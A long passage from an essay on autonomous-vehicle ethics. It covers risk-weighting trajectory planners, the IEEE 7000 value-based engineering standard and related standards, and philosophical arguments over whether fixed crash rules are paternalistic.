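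Adding the worst-off term at the same weight changes the decision again. This term ignores probability, so with the exponent γ at 1 its values are much larger than the others. On the scale of the table, it adds 500 to the close pass and 600 to the wide pass, which outweighs the other terms, and the car passes close to the cyclist. With γ at 15, it adds less than half a point to either path, and the car swings wide. Equal weights therefore don't give the principles equal influence, and a technical-looking exponent can determine how much room the cyclist gets.

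Responsibility also affects the planner's choice. If the planner leaves out the worst-off term, weights equality and the average equally, and assigns the cyclist more than about 63 per cent of the responsibility for the danger, it selects the close pass. That might be defensible if the cyclist is riding recklessly, but a planner can't always detect why someone acts as they do. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that a careless pedestrian differs morally from one who runs into the road to escape an attacker, and that software will miss some differences of this kind.

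The equality term can also favour a path that makes one person less safe and nobody safer, a problem philosophers call levelling down. Suppose a third path leaves the cyclist's risk at 10, as in the close pass, but raises the passenger's from 0 to 6. The average is 8 and the difference only 4, so with equal weights this path scores 12 and beats both others. In this planner, giving the average at least twice the weight of equality prevents the problem. With weights of 2 and 1, the close pass and the third path both score 20 and the wide pass scores 18, so the car swings wide.

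Another way to avoid levelling down is to make the penalty rise faster than the risk, so that a high risk to one person counts for more than the same total spread over many. If the planner squares each person's risk before adding, the close pass scores 100, the wide pass 85 and the third path 136. The car again swings wide, because that path has the lowest score, and extra risk to anyone makes a path worse.

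The maximum acceptable risk may matter more than any of these weights. If it were 8 thousandths, neither the close nor the wide pass would be acceptable, and the car would stay behind the cyclist. The cyclist would be safer and the passenger would arrive later. Most everyday conflicts between a car and a cyclist are probably closer to this trade-off between safety and delay than to a choice between two victims.

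### What the simulations found

Geisslinger's team tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from the United States, Europe and China. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and researchers had designed others to be dangerous. The team left out responsibility because the simulated road users followed fixed courses and did not react to the car. It gave the other principles equal weights. It compared the ethical planner with a selfish one, which counted only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk.

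Most risks were close to zero, so the team looked at the 100 highest for each group. Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The car faced about the same risk under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, while other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much less. This is encouraging because it suggests that passengers would give up little. But these are the planner's own estimates, and in the simulated crashes, the total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The team attributes this mismatch to inaccuracies in its risk model and the small number of crashes. Until someone runs a larger test, the evidence for fewer injuries is weaker than the evidence for lower estimated risk.

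Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that Geisslinger's planner estimates everyone's risk from the car's perspective. An autonomous vehicle overtaking through another driver's blind spot may be able to predict exactly where both vehicles are going, while the other driver is unaware of it. Their own planner therefore makes two estimates for each encounter: the risk to the car, based on the information it has about the other road user, and the risk to that road user, based on how well they can predict the car. An "egoistic" version minimises the first, an "altruistic" version the second, and a "collective" version the two together.

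The researchers ran 683 scenarios at junctions, at merges and on a highway, each seven times to cover the three versions and different levels of uncertainty about the car's movements. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent and increased the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. The altruistic version did worst overall, because it put the car at much greater risk without consistently reducing the risk to others much further. The collective version also adapted to how well others could predict the car's movements. In one merging scenario, it took a narrow gap when other drivers were fairly certain what the car would do, and waited for a larger one when they weren't.

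This improves how a planner estimates risk, but in the test, as in Geisslinger's, the other road users did not react to the car. The researchers also set the uncertainty about those road users by hand, since methods for estimating it are still at an early stage. The percentages measure the risk cost the planner calculates, not injuries. The collective version counts a unit of risk the same whoever bears it and has no separate term for equality, so it is closer to harm minimisation than its name might suggest.

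A neural network can also learn to divide risk. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained one by reinforcement learning on traffic Waymo recorded in six US cities. They used Geisslinger's harm formula and his average, equality and worst-off terms to build a measure of ethical risk, which the network had to keep low while making progress. High-risk moments are rare in recorded traffic, so the training repeated them more often. Li and Okhrin report that the network reduced ethical risk compared with simpler versions and still drove well.

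Their design contains further moral choices outside the ethical cost. The network earned 25 points for reaching its destination and lost 10 for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 15 for leaving the road. It also received information about at most four pedestrians and cyclists at a time, so a fifth person in a crowd would have no direct influence on its decision, however well the designers had balanced the weights.

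In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) returned to the crash dilemma and trained software to resolve it using people's preferences. The software could go straight, swerve left or swerve right in each of 200 written scenarios. Two people from a college population compared pairs of outcomes, and a model of their preferences supplied most of the reward in training. The software was supposed to minimise pedestrian casualties but did so in only 42.5 per cent of the test scenarios, because the two raters had favoured self-sacrifice. Always swerving left would have been right in half of the 200 scenarios. Two raters can't represent the public, but the experiment shows how easily a system that learns its values from people can adopt the values of whoever happened to be asked.

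### Moral choices inside the weights

The main objection to sharing out risk is that the weights are themselves a fixed moral choice, and are harder to see than a rule. Citizens can argue about whether a car should ever mount the pavement, but few could say whether γ should be 1 or 15, even though γ determined how close the car came to the cyclist in the example above.

The planner also implies an answer to the crash dilemmas it was supposed to avoid. In the earlier case, a car must either kill three pedestrians or hit a wall and kill its only passenger. The average risk is 0.75 if the car goes straight and 0.25 if it hits the wall. The equality and worst-off terms are the same either way, because in both cases one person's fate differs from the other three's and somebody dies. So the car hits the wall whatever the weights, as long as the average has a weight above zero. If the planner were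 set to treat the pedestrians as more than two-thirds responsible for being in the road, the car would hit them instead.

People who reject offsetting lives will therefore reject this part of the planner too. Supporters can reply that it only distributes risk, and Geisslinger and colleagues describe the approach as a shift from life-and-death decisions to the question of who is put at what risk. That description fits decisions about how much room to leave a cyclist, but it is much less convincing when the probabilities are close to 100 per cent. A designer could keep the planner for ordinary driving and add a separate rule for those cases, such as braking in the lane. The law may require limits on swerving anyway.

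Geisslinger and colleagues answer the wider objection by leaving the weights open. They used equal weights only as an example, and think the final weights should come from a consensus among all road users, perhaps varying between countries or even individuals. Supporters of risk management add that explicit weights have an advantage over a network whose values nobody wrote down, because investigators can trace the calculation after a crash, see which term decided the outcome and change that term.

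This is a good reply to anyone who would prefer to have no weights, since a car without them still divides risk, as in the example of the lorry and the small car. But the public can criticise a weight only if the company publishes it and people can understand its effects. Figures such as the average distance a car leaves when it passes a cyclist, or the share of injuries that fall on people outside the car, would be more informative than the weights alone. Letting individuals choose the weights would bring back the prisoner's dilemma of personal settings, so the weights that affect other people would have to be the same in all cars. Somebody would have to choose those weights and explain the choice.

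## Standards for ethical design

Before a company can set the weights in a trajectory planner, it has to decide whom to consult, what to count and who approves the result. A process standard sets out how the company must reach and record a design decision, but leaves the decision itself to the company. The most detailed one for ethical questions is IEEE 7000, published in 2021 by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional body behind the Wi-Fi standard.

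### Ethically Aligned Design

The committee that came up with the idea for IEEE 7000 was also working on a much broader document, the IEEE Global Initiative's *Ethically Aligned Design*. Its first edition, published in 2019, makes recommendations for "autonomous and intelligent systems" of every kind, from care robots to cars. Volunteer committees published a draft in December 2016 and received more than 200 pages of comments. A second draft a year later drew more than 300. By IEEE's count, over a thousand experts took part. The board of IEEE's standards association endorsed the result, though the text carries a disclaimer that its views are the authors' own.

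*Ethically Aligned Design* sets out eight general principles, which concern human rights, well-being, people's control of their data, effectiveness, transparency, accountability, misuse and competence. Effectiveness and transparency are the most relevant to how a car divides risk. Developers should measure how well their systems work, and for autonomous vehicles the document recommends figures for the whole fleet as well as for a single car. Fleet figures can reveal a pattern that no single crash would show, such as nine pedestrians dying for every passenger. People should also be able to discover the basis of any decision, so an investigator should be able to find out why a car passed so close to a cyclist.

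None of the principles determines how close a car may pass to a cyclist. The cyclist and the passenger both have human rights, and the well-being of both counts.

### Whose norms go into the machine

The IEEE Global Initiative addresses the question of whose values to build in by recommending that developers work with norms rather than values. Nobody knows how to represent a value such as fairness directly in software. A norm is an instruction to act in a certain way in a certain context, and researchers can observe it in people's behaviour. For example, developers can program "do not stand too close to people" once somebody has measured what people mean by "too close".

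The Initiative considers a universal set of norms unrealistic, but it advises against tailoring a machine completely to its user. Developers should study the community in which the machine will work, including its vulnerable and underrepresented members, and human rights should limit which norms they adopt. Community norms override a user's wishes, so a robot should refuse a racist owner's order to use derogatory language. Where norms conflict, developers should find out how people resolve the conflict, document how the system resolves it, and make that record available to users, the community and outside evaluators. A self-driving car's priorities, for instance, should reflect the laws and norms of the place where it drives.

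This would leave the passenger some choice of ethics settings, within limits that protect everyone else on the road, much like the restricted settings that Soltanzadeh and colleagues propose.

The weak point is that traffic norms can be bad. If drivers in a city usually pass cyclists with half a metre to spare, a car that follows observed behaviour will do the same. The Initiative could reply that cyclists belong to the community too, but then developers must choose between what drivers do and what cyclists want, and they can't settle that by observation. In *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) similarly argue that powerful people can establish harmful norms, so designers should first ask which value a norm serves. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote IEEE 7000, a standard that starts from values.

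### Machines that nudge

A nudge steers people's behaviour subtly, without forcing them. The Initiative discusses nudging by affective systems, which are machines that respond to or influence emotions, such as companion robots. It recommends that users opt in and be able to refuse, and that they can find out how, why and by whom they were nudged. Children and others who cannot give informed consent need extra protection. These conditions remove most paternalism in the strict sense, because a machine that nudges people with their agreement doesn't override their choice. For nudges that benefit other people, such as a robot encouraging its owner to give to charity, the Initiative mainly asks for openness about who benefits.

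It is more permissive about deception, which it says may be acceptable when it benefits the person deceived, for example in search and rescue or the care of elderly people. The designer would have to justify the deception, and an outside authority should certify the reasons. This comes much closer to strict paternalism and is hard to reconcile with the opt-in rule for nudges.

A car's default ethics setting works like a nudge, since most passengers would probably keep it. The opt-in rule cannot apply to it, because a default takes effect without the passenger choosing it. A carmaker could still tell passengers what the default is, whom it protects and how to change it. But a default that gives cyclists more room mainly benefits cyclists, and the Initiative offers the least guidance on nudges meant to benefit someone other than the person being nudged.

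### Describing the street and finding the stakeholders

IEEE authorised work on IEEE 7000 in 2016. According to an article in Technology and Society, several case studies tested a 2018 draft, and the working group then answered over a thousand comments in three ballots before IEEE approved the seventh draft. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, adopted the text in 2022 as part of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022). Two members of the working group, Spiekermann and Winkler, explain most fully how the standard works, in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (2022) and in a longer 2020 article written before the standard was final. They call the method value-based engineering.

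Suppose a robotaxi company uses it to decide how much room to leave a cyclist on the narrow road with the concrete pillar. In the invented figures used earlier, a close pass gives the cyclist a risk of 10 in 1,000 and the passenger none. A wide pass lowers the cyclist's risk to 2 in 1,000 but raises the passenger's to 9 in 1,000.

The company first describes what the system will do and where. For a robotaxi, this would include street widths, traffic speeds, where children ride to school and what the sensors miss at night. Spiekermann and Winkler want teams to visit the place if they can, and to imagine the product in use on a large scale. At two cyclists per ride, a fleet that completes 1.5 million rides a month passes cyclists three million times. The company must also look at its suppliers, because it may be unable to keep its promises to cyclists if it buys a trained driving network that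 it cannot inspect.

ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) acknowledge that the standard suits products with a known context better than generic ones, such as a computer chip with many uses. It suits a taxi service in one city better than a driving network sold to carmakers around the world, because the network's developer doesn't know which streets the cars will drive on.

The company then lists the stakeholders, meaning everyone the system may affect. Passengers are direct stakeholders because they use the car. Indirect stakeholders include cyclists, oncoming drivers, people stuck behind a waiting robotaxi and parents who won't let their children cycle. Spiekermann and Winkler require companies to involve representatives of both groups, including critics of the product. This may be the most valuable step for cyclists, who buy nothing from the company and would otherwise depend on its goodwill.

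### Eliciting and ranking values

A specialist called a value lead puts three questions to the stakeholders, each drawn from a moral theory.

| Moral theory | What the team asks | A possible answer about the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | What good and bad effects would the system have if many people used it? | Frequent close passes would injure some cyclists and frighten others off the road |
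| Virtue ethics | How would it affect people's character in the long run? | Riders may grow careless if cars always give way |
| Duty ethics | Which principles do you think society must preserve? | Nobody should face danger to save someone else a few seconds |

If the local culture has its own ethical tradition, the team adds a fourth question based on that.

The questions reveal concerns that a business plan leaves out. Spiekermann and Winkler tried them on a telemedicine start-up that planned to refer patients to specialists whom other doctors had rated highly. Its plan mentioned 12 values, such as convenience and efficiency. Stakeholder representatives came up with 253 possible benefits and 214 possible harms, including patients lying to get a sick note and envy between doctors. The analysts grouped these into 14 core values.

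The answers also depend on how the team asks. In a student exercise about tracking elderly customers in a fashion shop, a group that had read a standard list of values named privacy as the main ethical issue. Another group visited the shop, talked to customers and concluded that the customers cared most about getting help. A robotaxi company could likewise get different answers from cyclists if it interviewed them at a busy junction rather than in a meeting room.

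Company leaders and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values by seven criteria:

1. Stakeholders agree that the product is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm.
2. The company does not use people merely as a means.
3. Its leaders can take responsibility for the ranking under their own personal principles.
4. It respects any ethical principles it has already announced.
5. It can commit to the ranking in its business mission.
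6. It preserves the environment as far as possible.
7. It considers existing ethical guidelines.

Spiekermann and Winkler say the method does not treat core values as trade-offs. In their earlier article, they explain that some values are naturally higher than others, so respect between doctors, for example, outranks efficiency. Such a ranking can settle a conflict between safety and punctuality. If safety ranks higher, a robotaxi should wait behind a cyclist it can't pass safely.

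The ranking does not settle the conflict between the cyclist and the passenger, because safety is at stake for both. The company could list their safety as two separate values and put the cyclist's first, but the planner would still need a number for how much more the cyclist's risk counts. If it counts 1.1 times as much as the passenger's, the close pass scores 11 and the wide pass 11.2, so the car takes the lower score and passes close. At 1.2 times, which also puts the cyclist first, the scores are 12 and 11.4, and the car swings wide.

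### From values to a signed record

The company next breaks each core value down into more specific qualities. For safety, these might be that cars don't force a cyclist to swerve and that the passenger doesn't hit a fixed object. Because stakeholders rarely think of everything, the team fills gaps from the law and the philosophical literature. It then writes at least one "ethical value requirement" for each quality, with a testable threshold. Some requirements apply to the organisation rather than the software, such as a rule that the company must answer cyclists' complaints within a week.

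The team asks what could prevent the car from meeting each requirement and designs a control for each threat. Spiekermann and Winkler require a stricter procedure when a failure is likely to harm someone's life or health, as it is here. The team must judge how much damage each failure would do and how realistic each threat is, then choose controls accordingly and document the remaining risk.

All of this goes into a value register, whose numbering links every technical requirement to a value. The following example, with invented details, shows what the entry on overtaking cyclists might contain.

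| Part of the register | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Core value | Safety of everyone near the car |
| 1.1 Quality | A cyclist can ride steadily without a car hitting her or forcing her to swerve |
| 1.1.1 Requirement | The car overtakes only if the cyclist's estimated risk is at most 8 thousandths |
| 1.2 Quality | Overtaking does not put the passenger in serious danger |
| 1.2.1 Requirement | The car overtakes only if the passenger's estimated risk is at most 12 thousandths |
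| Threat | The cyclist swerves around a pothole |
| Control | The planner looks for potholes and waits if it finds one |
| Remaining risk | The sensors miss some potholes in rain |
| Disagreement | Passengers' representatives wanted a limit of 8 for passengers |
| Approval | Names and signatures of the chief executive and the responsible engineers |
| Check after launch | Passing distances and injuries, separately for cyclists and passengers |

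Under these limits, the car rejects the close pass and takes the wide one. The recorded disagreement matters because a limit of 8 for passengers would have ruled out the wide pass too, and the car would have stayed behind the cyclist.

Before launch, engineers test the car against the thresholds. After launch, the company keeps collecting feedback and returns to the earlier steps if a control fails or a new harm appears. It may also conclude early on that it should not build the product.

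Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, turn values into formal requirements and automatically check them for conflicts. They tried this on a network of medical sensors worn on the body. A similar tool for cars could detect that "leave the cyclist 1.5 metres" and "never cross the centre line" are incompatible on a narrow road. People would still have to decide which requirement gives way, but they would do so before a car faced that situation.

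### Three companies, one standard

IEEE 7000 does not supply the thresholds, and setting them is the moral choice. Companies could hold the same meetings, ask the same questions and complete the same register, yet choose different thresholds.

| | Cyclist's maximum risk | Passenger's maximum risk | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 8 | 12 | Swings wide |
| Company B | 12 | 8 | Passes close |
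| Company C | 8 | 8 | Stays behind the cyclist |

Company B might break the law in a country that sets a minimum passing distance, and its legal check should reveal that. Otherwise all three could conform to the standard. ISO/IEC/IEEE state that the processes "do not prescribe what is ethical and what is unethical", and that following the standard cannot guarantee an ethical system, because the result depends on the moral abilities and choices of the people who use it. They also leave the details of safety to other standards.

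The same applies to a crash dilemma. A company could record a decision to minimise harm, to brake in the lane or to protect the passengers. The standard does not settle whether its criterion about not using people merely as a means rules out sacrificing a bystander, and philosophers disagree about what that phrase excludes.

### Transparency, assumptions and ISO's guidance

IEEE 7001, a companion standard, covers what people can find out about an autonomous system. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), a comparison of approaches to AI governance, summarises it as requiring systems to disclose their operating logic and limitations, so that users can understand and contest decisions. The standard defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for different groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. After a close pass that ended in a crash, a high level of transparency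 would help an investigator reconstruct what the car detected and why it overtook, but the standard does not cover whether the car should have overtaken.

IEEE 2846, from 2022, looks much more technical. It lists the minimum assumptions that developers' models for judging whether a manoeuvre is safe must include about how other road users may reasonably behave, such as how hard the vehicle in front might brake. The standard leaves the values to developers or regulators, and those values can matter as much as any ethical weight. Suppose that overtaking a cyclist takes two seconds. If the company assumes that she might drift sideways at 0.3 metres a second, the car needs 0.6 metres of room to be sure of missing her, but if it assumes 0.8 metres a second, the car needs 1.6 metres. An engineer could choose between these figures without thinking of it as an ethical decision.

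ISO 39003, published in 2023, seems to be the standard closest to this subject. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of research, standards and regulation, gives its full title, which describes it as guidance on ethical considerations relating to safety for autonomous vehicles. The standard covers issues for designers to consider when planning how a vehicle will make decisions. As guidance, it imposes no requirements, and it does not recommend any particular outcome in a crash.

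A company could follow all four documents and still be free to choose whether its cars protect the cyclist or the passenger. Binding vehicle regulations are a separate matter.

### Status and adoption

IEEE (2021) lists IEEE 7000 as an active standard, free to download, with no revision under way. IEEE withdraws active status from standards that go ten years without a revision, so IEEE 7000 will need a revision by 2031 to stay active.

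IEEE describes the use of its standards as "wholly voluntary", and *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) still classes the whole 7000 series as voluntary. That paper also points out that the series relies on developers to deliberate about ethics during design, whereas the EU's AI Act relies more on enforcement. Voluntary use is a weakness when competition already pushes companies to favour their passengers, and companies with more to hide have less reason to adopt the standards.

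Certification could give companies a commercial reason to take part. In 2019 the IEEE Global Initiative announced a programme, later renamed CertifAIEd by IEEE, to award marks for transparency, accountability and the reduction of algorithmic bias. Such a mark could reassure a city choosing a robotaxi operator. But a car's decisions could be transparent even if it passes cyclists too closely, so the mark would not show that the company had divided risk fairly.

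The published trials of value-based engineering are also thin evidence of how carmakers would use such methods. Spiekermann and Winkler report on a telemedicine service, a UNICEF platform for young people and a few smaller projects, none of which involves a vehicle. The 2026 work by Silva Junior and colleagues is a feasibility study on medical sensors.

### Does the process change the product?

Most of the evidence that IEEE 7000 works comes from people who helped to create or promote it. IEEE reported in its launch announcement on Business Wire that test users had found ten issues per person, and presented this as evidence that the method can reduce project risks. Spiekermann and Winkler report that teams detect about ten times as many potential harms as with ordinary development methods. Both figures measure concerns that people raised, not harms that finished products avoided. The method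 asks many people three open questions about what could go wrong, so it will almost certainly produce a longer list of concerns than a process that doesn't ask them.

The telemedicine case is more informative because it went badly. The analysts recommended that the start-up become a platform on which doctors support each other's diagnoses. The chief executive preferred to offer every patient equal access to the best specialists, and did not want to hear that rating doctors could breed distrust among them. He spent another year negotiating with doctors' associations and abandoned the ratings after they refused to cooperate. The process had revealed the problem in advance, but the product changed only when people who could block it refused, and cyclists have no such power over a robotaxi company.

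The authors attribute the failure partly to timing, since the analysis came a year into the project. A carmaker that already had thousands of vehicles on the road would be in a worse position. The technical head of UNICEF's Yoma project was more positive, saying that the method brought an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system" and that he would use it again. This suggests a willing team can change its design a good deal, though it is one person's estimate in an interview with the method's own developers.

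Even a willing team may find it hard to show that it succeeded because, as Spiekermann and Winkler concede, many values are difficult to measure and people perceive them differently. They suggest judging a company partly by its documented effort to follow the process, and describe the register as "the objective proof of that intent". This is much too generous for cars. Company B could fill in its register sincerely and still injure more cyclists than its rivals. Injuries are easier to count than respect or trust, so there is no need to accept good intentions instead.

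Critics may also object that nobody elected the people who write standards. The working group for IEEE 7000 had 43 members, all volunteers, and the 77-person group that voted on the standard included 18 people who had helped write it. This would be a poor way to decide how much risk a cyclist should bear. But the standard only requires companies to consult cyclists, which is easier to accept from a small, unelected group.

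But the decision then falls to the company's executives, whom nobody elected either. They usually choose which cyclists to invite, and they take part in the ranking. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend that executives not impose their preferences without stakeholders' real consent, yet the telemedicine executive chose his own priority against the analysts' advice. Consultation can even make such a decision look more legitimate than it is, if the public hears that cyclists took part but not that they disagreed.

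### Recorded and hidden decisions

Defenders of process standards can reply that if a company skips the meetings, its cars still keep some passing distance, even if nobody chose it. With a register, somebody at least has to state the limit, give a reason and sign it. Spiekermann and Winkler think signing makes people more careful, and that a refusal to sign is a useful warning. They cite Volkswagen, where it took months to establish who had decided to build software that misrepresented the cars' emissions.

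Volkswagen is a doubtful example because people who intend to deceive regulators are unlikely to record their plan in a register. The confusion over Mercedes-Benz's policy in 2016 better supports the defenders' case, because a dated, signed entry stating a threshold would have cleared it up.

The register would have done so only if outsiders could read it. A cyclists' group that knows the limit is 12 thousandths can contest it or ask why the company rejected a lower one. IEEE 7000 allows companies to open their value choices to users, auditors and government agencies, and it includes a process for communicating with stakeholders. But in their 2020 account, Spiekermann and Winkler recommend publishing a short mission statement and intend the register mainly for project managers and auditors. A promise to "care about the safety of all road users" doesn't give cyclists a specific limit to contest.

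Governments could require robotaxi companies to follow IEEE 7000 without writing a crash rule of their own, because IEEE permits them to refer to its standards in legislation. The same law could require companies to publish the limits that affect other people and to report injuries separately for passengers, cyclists and pedestrians. The companies would still choose the limits, but they would have to defend them to people outside the vehicle.

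## Is a fixed crash rule paternalistic?

Whether a company or a parliament sets the limits on risk, the passenger no longer decides, and critics often call this paternalistic. They use the word for at least three different objections: that the rule overrides people for their own good, that it takes a decision away from the person entitled to make it, and that it imposes the state's view of what is morally right. An answer to one objection may not answer the others.

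### Three meanings of the word

Philosophers usually start from a definition by Gerald Dworkin. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, one person treats another paternalistically by doing something, or failing to do it, on three conditions:

1. It interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
2. The other person has not consented.
3. The only reason for it is a belief that it will make that person better off or otherwise promote their good.

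Dworkin has doubts about the word "only", because lawmakers often have several reasons for a rule. One way to handle such cases is to ask whether the rule would still make sense if we ignored its benefit to the people it restricts.

The definition fits the principle that Mill (1859) set out in *On Liberty* for using power over adults. Under it, society may compel people only "to prevent harm to others". Their own good is a reason to argue or plead with them, but not to force them. Once someone's conduct brings a "definite risk of damage" to another person, Mill treats it as a matter for morality or law. He wrote that nobody should be punished just for being drunk, but that a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty.

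A rule that protects pedestrians from a passenger's choices is therefore not paternalistic in this standard sense. Dworkin counts a ban on making cigarettes as paternalistic, although it restricts manufacturers, because it protects smokers from a harm they accept. He does not count a ban on air pollution as paternalistic, because the people who breathe the air never accepted the harm. A law against selfish crash settings resembles the pollution ban.

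Millar uses "paternalism" more widely, for leaving the passenger out of the decision even when the carmaker guesses right. In this sense the carmaker's motive is irrelevant, so the charge can apply to a company that cares only about sales. "Exclusion" is a clearer name for this complaint. *Internal and External Paternalism* partly agrees with Millar, since it counts decisions made with indifference to a person's values as paternalistic, as well as decisions that go against them. But it still requires the act to be for that person's own good.

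The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving's warning against a state that prescribes a "correct" ethical course is better described as an objection to moral prescription than to ordinary paternalism. The closest philosophical term is legal moralism, the view that the law may forbid an act simply because it is wrong. Moral paternalism, in which the state tries to protect a person's own character, is related, but hardly anyone defends crash rules on that ground. *Coercive public health policies need context-specific ethical justifications* credits the philosopher Joel Feinberg with a similar distinction between ordinary paternalism and attempts to prevent moral harm to a person.

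### Four machines

The table applies the three charges to two cars in a crash dilemma and to two machines from the commission's report.

| Machine | Overrides people for their own good | Excludes the person entitled to decide | Prescribes a morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car protects a passenger who would rather die than hit a child | Yes, if that is the maker's reason | Yes | Only if the law requires it |
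| Car sacrifices its passenger to save others | No | In part, since the others have a claim too | Yes, if the law requires it |
| Car refuses to start for a tired driver | Only if the aim is to protect the driver | In part, for the same reason | Hardly |
| Care robot forces a patient to take medicine | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose Steve, the passenger in the tunnel case, would rather hit the wall, but his car protects him and kills the child. If the engineers thought Steve's life was worth saving regardless of what he wanted, they treated him paternalistically in the strict sense. They also went further than many defenders of paternalism would. Dworkin distinguishes weak paternalists, who would correct only people's mistakes about how to achieve their aims, from strong ones, who would also correct the aims. A weak paternalist could stop Steve from hitting the wall if he wrongly believed that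 this would save the child, but not if he chose the wall because he valued the child's life above his own.

A carmaker could still check that Steve means it. Mill allows a similar check on a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. Someone who cannot warn him may hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage, but must let him go if he does. By the same reasoning, a carmaker could offer a menu on which passengers had to confirm a self-sacrificing setting the next day.

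If the engineers protected Steve only because protective cars sell better, Dworkin's third condition is not met. But Steve has just as much reason to complain, and the child still dies. Millar's wider sense of paternalism describes this wrong better than the standard sense does.

A car that sacrifices Steve to save others is not acting for his good, so the rule is not paternalistic in the strict sense, however strongly he objects. He can still complain, as the commission does, that the rule requires too much of him.

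One defence of mandatory settings appeals to passengers' own interests, arguing that selfish settings trap them in a prisoner's dilemma. A rule that gives people what they want by binding all of them isn't paternalistic, and Mill accepted a similar law while attacking Sunday legislation. Workers who wanted a day of rest could not keep one unless others did too, and if everybody worked on Sundays, they would do seven days' work for six days' wages. Mill therefore thought the law might suspend most work on that day. Passengers who would accept harm minimisation if everyone else did are in the same position as these workers. Passengers who would be safer with selfish cars are not, but the rule restricts them for other people's sake, which isn't paternalistic either.

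The charge of exclusion has some force because Steve's life is at stake. But Mill wanted to leave personal decisions to individuals because he thought such decisions should rest with "those who are to abide the consequences", and the child would have to live or die with the consequences as well.

A passenger has a much better case against a fixed rule when nobody else is at risk. Suppose a tree falls across an empty road, and a car with one adult aboard can hit it in two ways. One carries a 3 per cent risk of death and almost no risk of lasting injury. The other carries a 1 per cent risk of death and a 20 per cent risk of paralysis. Reasonable people will disagree about which is worse. A company that always picks the second because it puts survival first will override some passengers' preferences for their own good. The comparison with medicine works here, and a personal setting would not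 harm anyone else.

### The tired driver and the care robot

The commission imagines a car that will not start because the driver has not taken the required breaks on a long trip. It compares this with a care robot that forces a patient to take medication instead of just laying it out. It says people must keep the right to decide whether to drive tired and whether to take their medicine. In its view, commands that people have to obey are incompatible with the idea of an autonomous human being.

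The care robot is a clear case of paternalism, at least when the patient is competent and the illness is not infectious. If the patient is confused, even a critic of paternalism might allow someone to step in until it is clear what the patient wants. If the illness could spread, the medicine would also protect other people.

The tired driver is a poor match because he may kill somebody else, so he is more like Mill's policeman who is drunk on duty than like the patient. Some cars in Europe already have a similar lock for alcohol. *Drink Driving as the Commonest Drug Driving* describes how an alcohol interlock measures the driver's breath, lets the car start only if the alcohol level is below a set limit, and requires further samples during the journey. Some owners fit one voluntarily, and authorities can also require it to enforce drink-driving laws. It would be odd to call this paternalistic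 when the main danger is to other road users.

A lock for tired drivers would probably be less accurate, because missed breaks are a rough sign of fatigue. It would stop some alert drivers and let some exhausted ones drive. This is a good reason to start with a warning, which the commission approves of. But inaccuracy is a different fault from paternalism. The commission accepts that binding commands may be for legislators to weigh, which is more moderate than its conclusion about the tired driver.

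### Living under someone else's rule

The commission bases its objection to prescribed crash decisions on Kant's idea that people should decide moral questions for themselves. In its example of the hillside road, a human driver decides whether to risk his own death. In an automated car, a programmer or a learning system has made that decision for him. The commission calls this an external decision, made in the abstract and without any feel for the particular situation, even if the programmer picked the answer most people would accept. It concludes that people would become "heteronomous" in matters of life and death, meaning they would live under somebody else's rule instead of their own.

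This is a real loss, but the commission exaggerates how much choice the human driver has. Someone who sees children half a second before hitting them mostly reacts. A passenger who thinks about the question at home and picks a setting comes closer to Kant's ideal, so the argument supports personal settings better than leaving the choice to a driver's reflexes. Bus and airline passengers have always left such decisions to somebody else, and the children on the hillside have no say whoever decides.

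Automation can also give people more freedom. Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, distinguish control over driving decisions such as swerving, freedom to pursue a good life through mobility, and influence over public decisions about transport. They argue that partial automation better preserves control over driving, but that important mobility benefits require full automation. Someone who cannot drive can make new journeys in an autonomous vehicle without giving up any control they had before. Their most reasonable complaint about a fixed crash rule is that nobody consulted them about it.

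The commission itself prescribes some morality. Millar's committed animal lover, alone in her car, would rather hit a wall than a deer. The commission's rule 7, which puts people before animals, makes the car hit the deer, and she is the only person this protects. If the reason is her own safety, the rule is more paternalistic than any rule that protects pedestrians. The commission could reply that a human life must always come before an animal's, but that is a "correct" ethical course of the kind it warned about. A better defence is that one simple rule has practical advantages.

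### Taking the wheel, and losing it

The commission also asks whether drivers have a duty to leave the driving to a safer machine. It answers that "there is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom," and that autonomy includes the freedom to make objectively unreasonable decisions, such as driving more aggressively or exceeding an advisory speed limit. It fears a state that uses social engineering to stop such behaviour, supposedly in citizens' best interests. It has a similar worry about car insurance priced by how people drive, which only appears to be voluntary.

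The principle is sound, but the examples are badly chosen. Aggressive driving endangers other people, so a state can restrict it without claiming to know what is good for the driver. An override would also come too late in a crash dilemma. It is more useful earlier, when a passenger who notices children playing ahead could tell the car to slow down, which would rarely put anyone in danger.

If machines become much better drivers than people, a government might consider banning human driving. The commission says that freedom includes choosing not to use a technology, and it counts the enjoyment of driving among the things people would lose. It holds that a general gain in safety cannot by itself justify compulsion. Yet it says that introducing automated systems may be ethically required if they can prevent harm. These positions are compatible if governments must make safer cars available but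 may not force people to use them.

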